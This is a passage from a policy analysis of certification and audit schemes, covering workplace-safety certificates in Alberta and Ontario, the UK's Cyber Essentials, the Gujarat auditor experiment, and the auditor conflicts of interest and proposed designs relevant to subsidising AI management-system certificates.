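Alberta introduced the Certificate of Recognition (COR) in the mid-1990s, and most other provinces now have a version. An employer sets up a health and safety management system and an auditor scores it. The Government of Alberta expects the system to cover topics such as training, inspections, emergency planning and incident investigation. Ontario's scoring sheet, the Infrastructure Health & Safety Association's *COR 2020 Audit Tool*, awards some points for documents alone. For others, the auditor also interviews managers and workers and counts the positive and negative answers from each group, so workers can contradict the documents.

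To be certified in Alberta, a firm must score 80 per cent overall and at least 50 per cent on each element of the audit, according to *Partnerships in Injury Reduction (PIR)*, a guide from WCB-Alberta, the province's workers' compensation insurer. The certificate lasts three years. An outside auditor carries out the first audit and the firm audits itself in the next two years, so outside audits are less frequent than under ISO/IEC 42001, but the firm does not choose the questions or the pass mark.

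A certified firm can earn its refund in three ways, and the insurer uses whichever pays the most. A firm gets 10 per cent of the industry premium rate for holding the certificate in the first year and 5 per cent in each later year. A firm that cuts its claim costs gets 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of improvement, up to 20 per cent. A firm whose costs are well below its industry's average for two years running gets between 10 and 20 per cent.

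The refunds are modest for a small firm. *A Tale of Two WCB Accounts*, from Alberta's road transport association (AMTA), gives the example of a company with $800,000 in insurable earnings, for which a 10 per cent refund is worth $3,480 (all Canadian figures here are in Canadian dollars). The certificate alone would bring in $1,740 a year after the first year, while the maximum refund for lower claims would be $6,960. Access to contracts may matter more than either refund, since major construction and oil companies require contractors to hold a COR before they can bid.

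WCB-Alberta's *Refunds by year* (2026) forecasts province-wide refunds of about $106.5 million for 2025. WCB-Alberta's *COR Holders* (2026) lists 10,212 certified employers due a refund, which makes the average about $10,400. It also reports that certified employers covered over 43 per cent of Alberta's workforce. Unlike a ministry that pays for AI certificates, the payer here is an insurer, which saves money when injuries fall and sees every claim.

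### Injury rates after certification

McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System*, used data from 2000 to 2015 to compare 14,377 Alberta firms that became certified with 11,338 similar firms that did not. They used matched difference-in-differences, which compares the changes over time in the two groups. Suppose both groups start with 4 injuries per 100 workers a year, and the rate falls to 3 in the certified firms and 3.5 in the others. The certified firms' rate is then 14 per cent lower than if it had changed as the uncertified firms' rate did.

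The study's main result is that the rate of lost-time injuries fell 14 per cent more in certified firms, with a margin of error of about 3 points. These injuries keep a worker away beyond the day of the accident. The rate of disabling injuries fell only 3 per cent more. This wider category also includes injuries after which the worker stays on with modified duties, such as desk work for a driver with a bad knee.

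*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) gives more detail on the same data. The researchers matched firms on industry, size, premium rate and year, which reduced the estimated effect on lost-time injuries by a third, from 21 per cent. It might shrink further if they could also match on things the insurer does not record, such as safety culture or past inspections. As in the ISO 14001 studies, the arrival of a keen new manager could also explain both the certificate and the improvement. McLeod and colleagues accept this. They interpret their result as showing that the audit identifies safer firms, and advise caution about whether certification itself reduced the risk.

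The study also left out nearly 1,000 firms that had only one year of certification. Some had probably certified late in the period, but others may have lost interest, and a ministry that subsidises certificates pays for those firms too.

Other provinces had broadly similar results. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that lost-time injuries fell by an extra 12 to 14 per cent at certified employers across British Columbia and Alberta. Macpherson and McLeod's *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system* (2026) matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others and found a 28 per cent fall. They found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and warn that unmeasured selection may explain part of the effect in construction.

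One research group at the University of British Columbia carried out all these evaluations, often with funding from the bodies that run the schemes. ConstructConnect reports that the Infrastructure Health and Safety Association, which publishes the audit tool, funded the Ontario study. The researchers have published unflattering results, but replication by others would be useful.

The effect also varied by industry. In Alberta it was largest in manufacturing, at 25 per cent, and absent in oil and gas. McLeod and colleagues suggest that a factory changes little from week to week, so an audit there gives a better picture of the whole year than an audit of a building site. That would make audits of AI developers less informative, since developers may update their systems every few weeks. But in the first evaluation in British Columbia, described in the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds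 COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016), the effect was largest in forestry and construction and small in manufacturing, so workplace stability is not the whole explanation.

### Prevention or claims management

A firm can reduce its count of lost-time injuries without making anyone safer, because a worker who breaks a wrist and spends six weeks answering the phone is not counted as losing time. In the AMTA example, several employees get hurt, most accept modified duties, and one declines and uses two weeks of holiday to recover. The company ends the year with no lost-time claims from these injuries, and its low claim costs earn it the maximum discount. Modified duties can benefit workers by keeping them in touch with their jobs, but they do not prevent injuries.

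McLeod and colleagues' results by period suggest that much of this happened in the early years. The table shows the change in certified firms relative to similar uncertified ones.

| Type of injury | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | −12% | −12% | −21% |
| Modified duties, no lost time | +47% | +28% | −2% |
| All disabling injuries | +4% | −2% | −13% |

Suppose that, without certification, a group of firms would have had 100 disabling injuries, 73 with lost time and 27 with modified duties only. (This is roughly the mix at which the three estimates agree.) The estimates in the first column imply that certification would reduce the 73 to 64 and raise the 27 to 40, for a total of 104. Fewer injured workers would be at home and more would be on modified duties, but the number injured would not fall.

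A more charitable interpretation is that a firm with a new reporting system may record sprains that nobody used to mention, which would hide some real prevention. Either way, a ministry that looked only at lost-time injuries in 2005 would have concluded that the scheme was preventing about one injury in eight, even though the total had not fallen.

The last column, for 2011–2015, is much more encouraging. Lost-time injuries fell by a fifth and injuries with modified duties did not rise, so a shift between those two categories cannot explain the fall. Some injuries may have moved into an even milder category, excluded from the disabling total, in which the worker needs only medical treatment and returns to normal work.

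Ontario's results leave the same doubt. Macpherson and McLeod found no change in injuries without lost time, with a margin of 8 per cent either way. If firms had only relabelled their lost-time injuries, injuries without lost time should have risen, but perhaps by too little to detect. Suppose there are four injuries without lost time for every one with it. Relabelling 28 per cent of the lost-time injuries would then increase the milder group by only 7 per cent, which is within the margin. However, the rate of injuries classed in the study as "high-impact" also fell, by 20 per cent. If these are as serious as the name suggests, firms would find it harder to avoid recording lost time by giving the injured workers desk work.

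Unreported injuries are a further problem. The Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C.* reports that about half of the province's workers with a lost-time injury or illness do not tell the insurer. This is mostly because they do not know they can claim or think it is not worth the time, but 4 to 13 per cent of injured workers face pressure or inducements from their employer not to claim. McLeod and colleagues point out that under-reporting inflates the estimated effect of certification only if certified firms hide more injuries after certification than before. Alberta gives firms a reason to do so, because its largest refunds depend on low claims. British Columbia pays certified firms a flat 10 per cent whatever their claims, yet the estimated effects in the two provinces are close. This is some evidence that suppression is not the main explanation, though firms may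 have other reasons to keep their claims down.

Certification probably prevented injuries in Alberta's larger firms by the end of the period. The 13 per cent fall in disabling injuries is a better guide to how many it prevented than the fall in lost-time injuries, though selection may account for part of that 13 per cent.

### Small employers and audit scores

Alberta has a lighter version of the certificate for employers with up to ten employees. The owner fills in a self-assessment with fewer requirements, and a safety association reviews it. McLeod and colleagues found that this version had little or no effect on injuries. Almost half of the small employers' audits scored 100 per cent, and employers with higher scores had no fewer injuries than those with lower scores. An insurer can't use such scores to identify safer employers, and an employer with a perfect score gets no list of things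 to fix.

It is hard to tell whether self-assessment or firm size explains why Ontario's small firms showed no benefit. Across all versions of the certificate, lost-time injuries fell 9 per cent in firms with fewer than 20 employees and 16 per cent in larger ones, so certification seemed to help some fairly small firms. Self-assessment and size probably both contributed. Small firms often lack the staff to run a management system, as in Greece, and a lighter audit does little to reveal that shortage.

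In the full version, scores did correlate with injury rates. Alberta firms with lower scores tended to have higher injury rates. The Institute for Work & Health reports that in British Columbia's construction industry, firms that scored between 96 and 100 per cent had clearly fewer injuries than those that just reached the pass mark of 80 per cent. Most of the difference came from six of the audit's 14 elements, especially incident investigation and reporting, and hazard assessment and control.

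A single pass mark makes poor use of evidence about which elements predict injuries. Suppose 14 elements count equally under Alberta's rules. A firm could score 50 per cent on both investigation and hazard control, average 85 per cent on the other 12, and pass with exactly 80. It would get the same percentage refund for holding the certificate as a firm with full marks. An insurer could instead require 80 per cent on the elements that predict injuries, or pay more for high scores on them.

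Copying this for AI straight away would be risky. Researchers could identify the six elements only because they had thousands of scores to compare with later injuries, and nobody has made a similar comparison for the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001. Once money depends on a particular element, firms also have more reason to coach their staff for it, and the score may stop predicting anything.

### Payment for each new practice in Ontario

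Ontario's compensation insurer launched a different kind of reward, the Health and Safety Excellence program, in November 2019. A firm chooses up to five topics from a list of 41, such as hazard reporting or preventive maintenance, and has 12 months to put them into practice. It earns a premium rebate for each topic it completes. Sharpe, Peck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring the implementation of a new voluntary occupational health and safety program* that only new or significantly improved practices count. The firm submits an account of what it did, with documents, photographs or videos, and a validator decides whether the practice has become part of daily work. If there are gaps, the firm may get 60 days to fix them.

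This rule deals directly with additionality, because the insurer does not pay for what a firm was already doing. However, in interviews with 76 people from 71 firms, Sharpe and colleagues found that firms with advanced safety systems had difficulty with the programme, as did small firms with few resources. Paying only for improvement leaves out firms that have already done the work, and they may reasonably feel punished for it.

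Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, compared 1,680 participating firms with similar firms that never joined. They found no significant effect on lost-time injuries overall, but the pandemic began a few months after the launch, and infections at work counted as injuries. Without COVID-19 claims, lost-time injuries fell 9 per cent more among firms that joined in the first five months than among the comparison firms, and 11 per cent more among those that joined in the following year. The relative fall was largest among manufacturers, at 19 per cent, while construction firms, healthcare providers and smaller firms showed no clear benefit.

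These effects are smaller than most of those for COR, so the evidence does not show that paying by topic works better than paying for a certificate. However, an insurer can run such a scheme for over a thousand firms. Extending it to every business may be hard, since The Safety Mag's *Five years of data shows Ontario safety program is cutting injuries* reports that the programme reaches only 5 to 10 per cent of the province's businesses.

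An AI agency could use the same rule and pay Birch for starting to test its software for age bias, but not for promising those tests in a written policy. A photograph would not be enough proof, because Birch could document one test, collect the rebate and never run another. The agency would have to ask for dated records from several releases.

### The two levels of Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials covers five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. The controls are meant to stop common attacks that need little skill. A certificate lasts one year, and firms can choose between two levels.

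For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs off the answers, and a certification body reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements, but an independent tester also examines a sample of the firm's systems. A manager who wrongly believes that every laptop has the latest updates can pass the basic level without lying, while a tester who checks ten laptops may well find one that is missing them.

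Even the basic level has an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, because the scheme fixes the controls. A firm cannot, for example, decide to leave its laptops without updates for a year. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. That is good evidence that the controls work when they are in place, but it does not establish that certified firms keep them in place all year.

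The evaluation also surveyed 53 organisations that held the information security certificate ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent said they met only some of the five technical controls. The sample is small, and ISO/IEC 27001 allows a firm to decide that a control is unnecessary. Still, about 22 organisations had passed a much longer and more expensive audit without having all the protections that the British government considers basic. Similarly, an AI developer could easily be certified without running all the basic tests on its models.

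### The 92 per cent figure

British officials have twice used insurance data to argue that the Cyber Essentials scheme works. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations with the certification made 80 per cent fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, put the figure at 92 per cent in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said that the government could now prove that the scheme improves security.

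Clark's figure does not prove that certification reduces claims, because it compares firms that chose to certify with firms that did not, and these differ in many other ways. Suppose that the certificate has no effect, that careful firms have a 0.2 per cent chance of making a claim in a year, and that careless firms have a 4 per cent chance. If all certified firms are careful and 60 per cent of uncertified firms are careless, the uncertified firms make claims at an average rate of 2.48 per cent. Certified firms then make 92 per cent fewer claims, entirely because they are more careful.

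These assumptions are extreme, since they require careless firms to make 20 times as many claims as careful ones and never hold a certificate. If careless firms made only four times as many claims, at 4 per cent against 1 per cent, selection would produce a gap of 64 per cent. The controls would then have to prevent more than three quarters of the certified firms' remaining claims to raise the gap to 92 per cent. Selection could therefore account for much of the 92 per cent gap, but it is unlikely to account for all of it, particularly given the technical evidence that the controls block common attacks.

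Small numbers may also explain why the figure rose from 80 to 92 per cent. If a group of uncertified firms made 25 claims, a comparable group of certified firms would make five at 80 per cent fewer and two at 92 per cent fewer, so three companies could account for the whole improvement. The speech gave neither the number of claims nor any adjustment for firm size or industry.

An insurer could make a better comparison by using the method of the Canadian studies. Comparing firms that hold Cyber Essentials with firms that hold Cyber Essentials Plus would also help show how much the independent test adds. Firms that pay for the test are probably more careful to begin with, so matching would matter there too.

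### What certified firms told the evaluators

For the 2024 evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Of the certified group, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91 per cent said the scheme had made them more confident of their protection. But organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high understanding and confidence. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence. If they are right, confidence is a poor measure of security for either group.

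Certified organisations also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme. If they are right, the scheme added little and most of the gap in insurance claims reflects selection. The evaluators suspect overconfidence here too, because some users said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. But dismissing the answers about controls as overconfident makes it harder to justify relying on the same people's favourable answers.

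In the survey, 76 per cent of users said they had taken security measures beyond the five controls, such as hiring testers to attack their systems. The most common main reason for first certifying, given by 35 per cent, was that a government contract required it. Users also said that a third of their contracts over the past year had required certification. Greek manufacturers that certified for the sake of public contracts often complied only symbolically. Fixed technical controls leave less room for symbolic compliance, although a questionnaire leaves more room for it than a test does.

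Users were much less sure about results. Only 8 per cent had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, and 57 per cent found it too hard to tell. Their uncertainty may be reasonable, because a small firm that suffers one serious attack in ten years cannot learn much from a single year without one.

### Two British subsidies in 2026

In November 2026, EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* reported on two new subsidies. One, the First Step Fund, has £2.4 million to cut the fee for a firm's first Cyber Essentials certificate by 75 per cent. It is open to firms with fewer than 250 employees that have not held the certificate in the past four years, and it closes in March 2027 or when the money runs out.

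| Employees | Normal fee | Discounted fee | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | £320 | £80 | £240 |
| 10–49 | £440 | £110 | £330 |
| 50–249 | £500 | £125 | £375 |

All the fees exclude value-added tax. The government expects about 6,000 firms to benefit, which works out at £400 of the fund for each.

The four-year rule is a sensible way to avoid paying for renewals, but it does not exclude first-time applicants whose customers already insist on the certificate. There may be many of these applicants, since contracts often require it.

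The fee may not be what deters most firms. Government research puts the average cost of a significant cyberattack at nearly £195,000, though the estimate is rough, relies mainly on American data and covers firms of all sizes. If a firm with nine employees expected to lose a tenth of that in an attack, it would recover the full £320 fee if certification lowered its annual chance of an attack by 1.6 percentage points. A firm that declines at that price probably doubts the benefit, has not thought about it, or lacks the time and skill to put the controls in place. A £240 discount solves none of these problems, although the publicity might prompt some firms to consider certification.

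The other subsidy deals with the shortage of skill. A grant of up to £7 million, open until March 2029, pays for first-time certification and tailored help from a Cyber Advisor. To qualify, a firm needs a customer to nominate it and guide it through the application, and that customer must have signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a voluntary commitment with more than 230 signatories. The government expects about 8,000 firms to benefit, which works out at up to £875 each, more than twice as much per firm as the First Step Fund.

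The extra money is probably well spent because, unlike a discount, an adviser can fix a firewall. The nomination is also clever, because a large customer has its own reasons to nominate suppliers whose weaknesses could harm it, and it can keep questioning them after the government has paid. The drawback is that such a customer might have demanded the certificate anyway, in which case the grant covers a cost that the customer and its suppliers would have borne.

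The government could learn more from these subsidies by taking two simple measurements. First, because each certificate lasts a year, it could count how many firms renew at the full price. A low renewal rate would suggest that firms saw little value in the certificate, though a high one could just mean that their customers required it. Second, if the First Step Fund runs out early, the government could compare claims from firms that applied just in time with claims from those that applied just too late. The fund handles applications in order, so the two groups should be much alike. At a claim rate of 2 per cent a year, 6,000 firms would make about 120 claims, enough to detect only a large effect.

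### Lessons for AI certificates

In the more successful versions of these schemes, an outside party sets the standard for passing and checks some evidence beyond the firm's own statement. The COR audit has a pass mark and interviews with workers, and Cyber Essentials Plus has a tester. ISO/IEC 42001 has an auditor and interviews, but the firm sets its own thresholds. A subsidy programme could add a few fixed requirements without waiting for ISO to change the standard. Incident investigation and hazard control are reasonable candidates because they predicted injuries on building sites and have obvious equivalents in AI, but it is a guess that they would predict harm from software.

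An annual reward also seems better suited to lasting change than a single grant. An Alberta firm that loses its certificate loses its refund, whereas Birch could take a grant in the first year and neglect its tests in the second. Among the Alberta firms certified for longest, the estimated fall in lost-time injuries was 12 per cent in the first three years and 27 per cent after the twelfth. Firms dropping out may exaggerate this trend, as with long-held ISO 14001 certificates. No evaluation has isolated the effect of annual payment, and McLeod and colleagues list the effect of different rebates as a question for future research.

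AI most clearly lacks a shared record of claims. Alberta's record works because of how its insurance is set up. Workers who report an injury get money without having to prove that their employer was at fault. One insurer holds the records of both certified and uncertified firms, defines an injury the same way for both, and can estimate from payrolls how many people were at risk. Even so, half of lost-time injuries in neighbouring British Columbia go unreported.

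An older applicant whom Birch's software ranks too low has none of these reasons to come forward. The applicant probably does not know that software was involved, cannot see how others fared, and gets no payment for reporting a problem. Birch's insurer, if it has one that covers such errors, hears about the problem only if somebody sues. People outside the company also do not know how many applicants the software ranked, so they cannot tell whether ten complaints would be many or few.

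Commercial AI insurance may grow and fill part of this gap, but the British experience suggests that private claims data will not be enough. Cyber insurers there have had claims data for years, yet the public has only a single percentage that compares two different kinds of firm. A ministry that wants to repeat the Alberta study for AI would need agreed definitions of harm and records from both certified and uncertified firms. It would need to start collecting those records before it pays the first subsidy, since nobody can reconstruct later how often a system failed before its maker was certified. AI incidents may be too rare for this to work with a few hundred firms, in which case the ministry would have to rely on tests of the systems instead of claims.

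## Who checks the firm and who pays the checker

Alberta's insurer gains from strict safety audits because it pays the claims when workers get hurt. A company that certifies AI management systems has much less at stake when a certified system harms someone, and its income comes from firms that want certificates.

### Who gains from a pass

Under the international rules for certification bodies, clients who pay for certification are a potential threat to impartiality. Accredia (2020), Italy's accreditation body, restates this principle and gives the example of a certification body that depends on a single important client. Its remedies include more surveillance.

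Suppose a certification body charges $10,000 for a first audit and $3,500 for each of the two surveillance audits that follow. If it refuses the certificate, it keeps the $10,000 but loses $7,000 over the next two years, and probably the fee for the recertification audit as well. It can instead let the client fix a major failure and continue, but each extra demand takes the client time and money. A client that expects trouble can choose another auditor.

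A subsidy paid on certification gives the firm more to lose from a failed audit. If a ministry pays 75 per cent of the first fee once the firm is certified, failing costs the firm $7,500 on top of any lost sales. A deadline makes this worse. In Bucheon, an auditor who asks in October for another month of work could cost the client its whole grant. The consultant who prepared the documents also wants a pass, because successful clients attract new ones. Even the ministry gains from a pass if it has promised a certain number of certificates. The job applicants whom Birch's software might rank unfairly have no say in the process.

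Certification bodies have reasons to be strict. They can lose their accreditation, and buyers may learn to distrust their certificates. The best evidence on how well these incentives work comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were that auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

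Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900).
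- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically within ten days or so.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

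#### False reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. A reading just under the limit presumably attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

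The table covers all the pollutants and is derived from the study's main estimates. The last row is the equivalent of a false pass rate. It assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
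| Share of excessive readings that auditors missed | 65% | 14% |

Under the old system, false reports of compliance made up about 29 per cent of all readings. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the reform applied, so the drop did not simply reflect better auditors moving to the reformed plants. Some false reporting continued. Auditors at reformed plants still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

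#### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at plants in the other group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, 0.2 standard deviations is about 40 milligrams per litre at plants that discharge without further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the overall reduction at 28 per cent.

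The emissions result is less secure than the reporting result. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system also affect the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had poor records.

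The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many stayed over the limit. These plants probably responded most to honest audits because a bad report had more serious consequences for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

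Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the cost figure excludes part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

#### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy. Every reformed plant got all four, and the sample was too small to test each one alone.

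When auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, the pollution they reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, because auditors under the old system tended to report more accurately at other plants under that system after back-checkers visited one of their clients.

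Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, less than the estimated 26,000 extra it cost to do the work properly rather than skip it. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money or shared it with the client. Back-checks would be weaker if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. A ministry that copies only one part therefore has no good reason to expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

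Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work, but that the changes include only part of what the researchers tested. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

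#### How far this applies to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in AI certification, but the reform is harder to copy. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor judges whether a firm's procedures are adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. Back-checks of AI certification therefore need something repeatable, such as a test of the AI system or a search for dated records of particular releases.

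The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory. A plant that disliked its assigned auditor could not legally skip the audit, although around 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no report. An AI firm can turn down a subsidy and hire its own auditor. The firms that do so may be those with the most to hide. That would make the subsidised certificates more trustworthy, but only if buyers can tell which certificates came from the scheme.

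### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) deals mainly with competence and conflicts of interest other than the fee. A certification body may not provide its ISO/IEC 42001 clients with consultancy on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". Its auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend particular solutions. It may teach public courses if it gives only generic, publicly available information.

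The general rulebook, which NABCB reproduces alongside these rules, adds a waiting period. If a consultancy with ties to the certification body has advised a firm, the usual remedy is to wait two years before certifying that firm. The same period applies to an auditor who has advised the firm. A certification body also may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultancy.

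These rules stop auditors from auditing their own work. But Birch bought its documents from an independent consultant, and nothing prevents that consultant from recommending an auditor known to be quick. The general rulebook doesn't ban commissions for referring new clients outright, but it lists them as a possible threat to impartiality that the certification body must assess and reduce.

ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about who does the work. A certification body cannot outsource the audit to another organisation, though it can hire individual outside auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education, at least 24 hours of audit training, and experience of at least ten audit days or three full management system audits. The audit leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, information security audits can count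 instead, because few people had taken part in ISO/IEC 42001 audits when the standard came out. Many early audit leaders may therefore know more about auditing than about AI.

The certification body must also have insurance or similar cover for injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to its clients' turnover. In principle, this gives an insurer a reason to ask how carefully the body audits. But the cover applies only to damage caused by a client's failure to follow ISO/IEC 42001, which a victim would find hard to prove.

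The client still chooses and pays the certification body. It can also object to individual auditors, and the certification body must change the team if the objection is valid. The certification body must periodically observe its own auditors at work, and assessors from the accreditation body may watch an audit, but the certification body and the client must agree to any observers beforehand. An auditor is likely to be more careful with an assessor in the room, so this is a weaker check than Gujarat's unannounced visits.

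### The allegations against Delve

Rules for certification bodies do not cover the companies that sell software for preparing certification evidence. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get firms through compliance certification in days rather than weeks or months. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports on a post that accuses Delve of lying about security measures and fabricating evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. The post also claims Delve "scammed" hundreds of clients. Delve did not respond to Inc.'s request for comment.

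These are allegations, and later events do not prove them. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and that Delve's chief operating officer posted that Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways. An investor may drop a company to avoid bad publicity even if the accusations are false.

The case matters for AI certification because Delve's product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes ISO 42001 among its supported standards. The listing is not evidence that anyone obtained an AI certificate improperly, but the alleged method would suit a firm like Birch very well. An auditor can't tell from the minutes alone that a meeting was invented, and has to ask the people who supposedly attended. An auditor who competes on speed and price has little reason to do so. Legitimate software can save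 honest firms much clerical work, so a ministry should not refuse to fund firms that use it. It could instead have a back-checker rerun one of the recorded tests.

### Newer arrangements

Several governments are creating roles for outside checkers of AI. Singapore's new accreditation scheme for AI testing companies should make it harder for incompetent testers to win business, and a second tester can try to repeat the first one's results. But accreditation does not by itself remove the conflict of interest, because testers in Singapore's sandbox still negotiate their price with the client, and one who finds embarrassing faults may not be hired again.

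In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. These bodies will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives set by the state, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026). This fixes one weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a firm like Birch choose its own undemanding objectives. If developers can choose among several verifiers, though, they can still look for the most lenient one. The state would then need to compare the verifiers' findings, for example by having two of them assess the same system.

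From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. A legal duty creates steady demand for audits, but Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and the auditors still missed about two thirds of excessive readings. There are also far fewer frontier developers than textile factories, so an auditor that loses one as a client may lose a large part of its income, as in Accredia's example.

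Researchers have also proposed assurance levels for audits of frontier developers, which would grade an audit by how much confidence it can justify, based on factors such as the auditor's access and time. A week spent reading a company's documents would earn a lower level than months of testing its models and checking its internal records. Such levels would help with ISO/IEC 42001 too, where a certificate looks the same whether or not the auditor saw the source code. But levels describe how thorough an audit was, and a thorough auditor who depends on the client can still leave out bad news.

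### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the broadest recent argument for independent certification. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results that outsiders can verify. Buyers cannot tell which companies are careful. Publishing a system's weaknesses can even hurt its maker, because it gives a list of faults to regulators, competitors and people who might sue. A certificate could inform buyers without the company having to publish every fault.

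They compare ten existing instruments. They judge that ISO/IEC 42001 is strong on assurance and on covering a system's life cycle, but offers nothing on real-world impact or as a signal to the market. They propose a tiered certificate, and independent bodies would examine systems in use to award it. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible companies already have, and higher tiers would require proof that a system benefits people.

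One objection is that companies lack the means to measure such things. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that frontier developers already hold test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. This reply is convincing for large developers but less so for a company with 40 staff. Even large developers have little evidence of benefit, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues imply when they complain that suitable measures are lacking.

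Another objection is that regulation is more legitimate and has more force than certification. The paper's answer is that certification can operate while legislators catch up, and that the two complement each other. This seems right, but a weak certificate could also give legislators an excuse to wait.

Buyers may not care about certificates, which the paper calls perhaps the most practical objection. It proposes building certificates into public purchasing, investment decisions and insurance prices. Its model is SOC 2, an American standard for auditing how service companies protect customer data, which became close to compulsory because large customers demanded it from suppliers. SOC 2 shows that buyers can create demand for a certificate, but Delve also advertised support for SOC 2, and suppliers who need a certificate to win a contract will want it fast. Greek manufacturers responded to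 purchasing requirements mostly with paperwork.

Certifiers may also become too close to the industry. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for certifiers without conflicts of interest, public-interest governance, open methods and regular comparisons between certifiers. These conditions are sensible, but the paper does not settle who would appoint certifiers or pay them, and evidence from Gujarat suggests that both matter a great deal.

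### Choices for a funder

A ministry that already pays most of an audit fee can, at little extra cost, change who hires the auditor. It can collect the firm's share, add the subsidy and pay the auditor a fixed fee whatever the result, rather than reimbursing the firm. The firm can still contribute, as plants in Gujarat do, because paying a set price to an auditor it did not choose gives it little influence over the audit.

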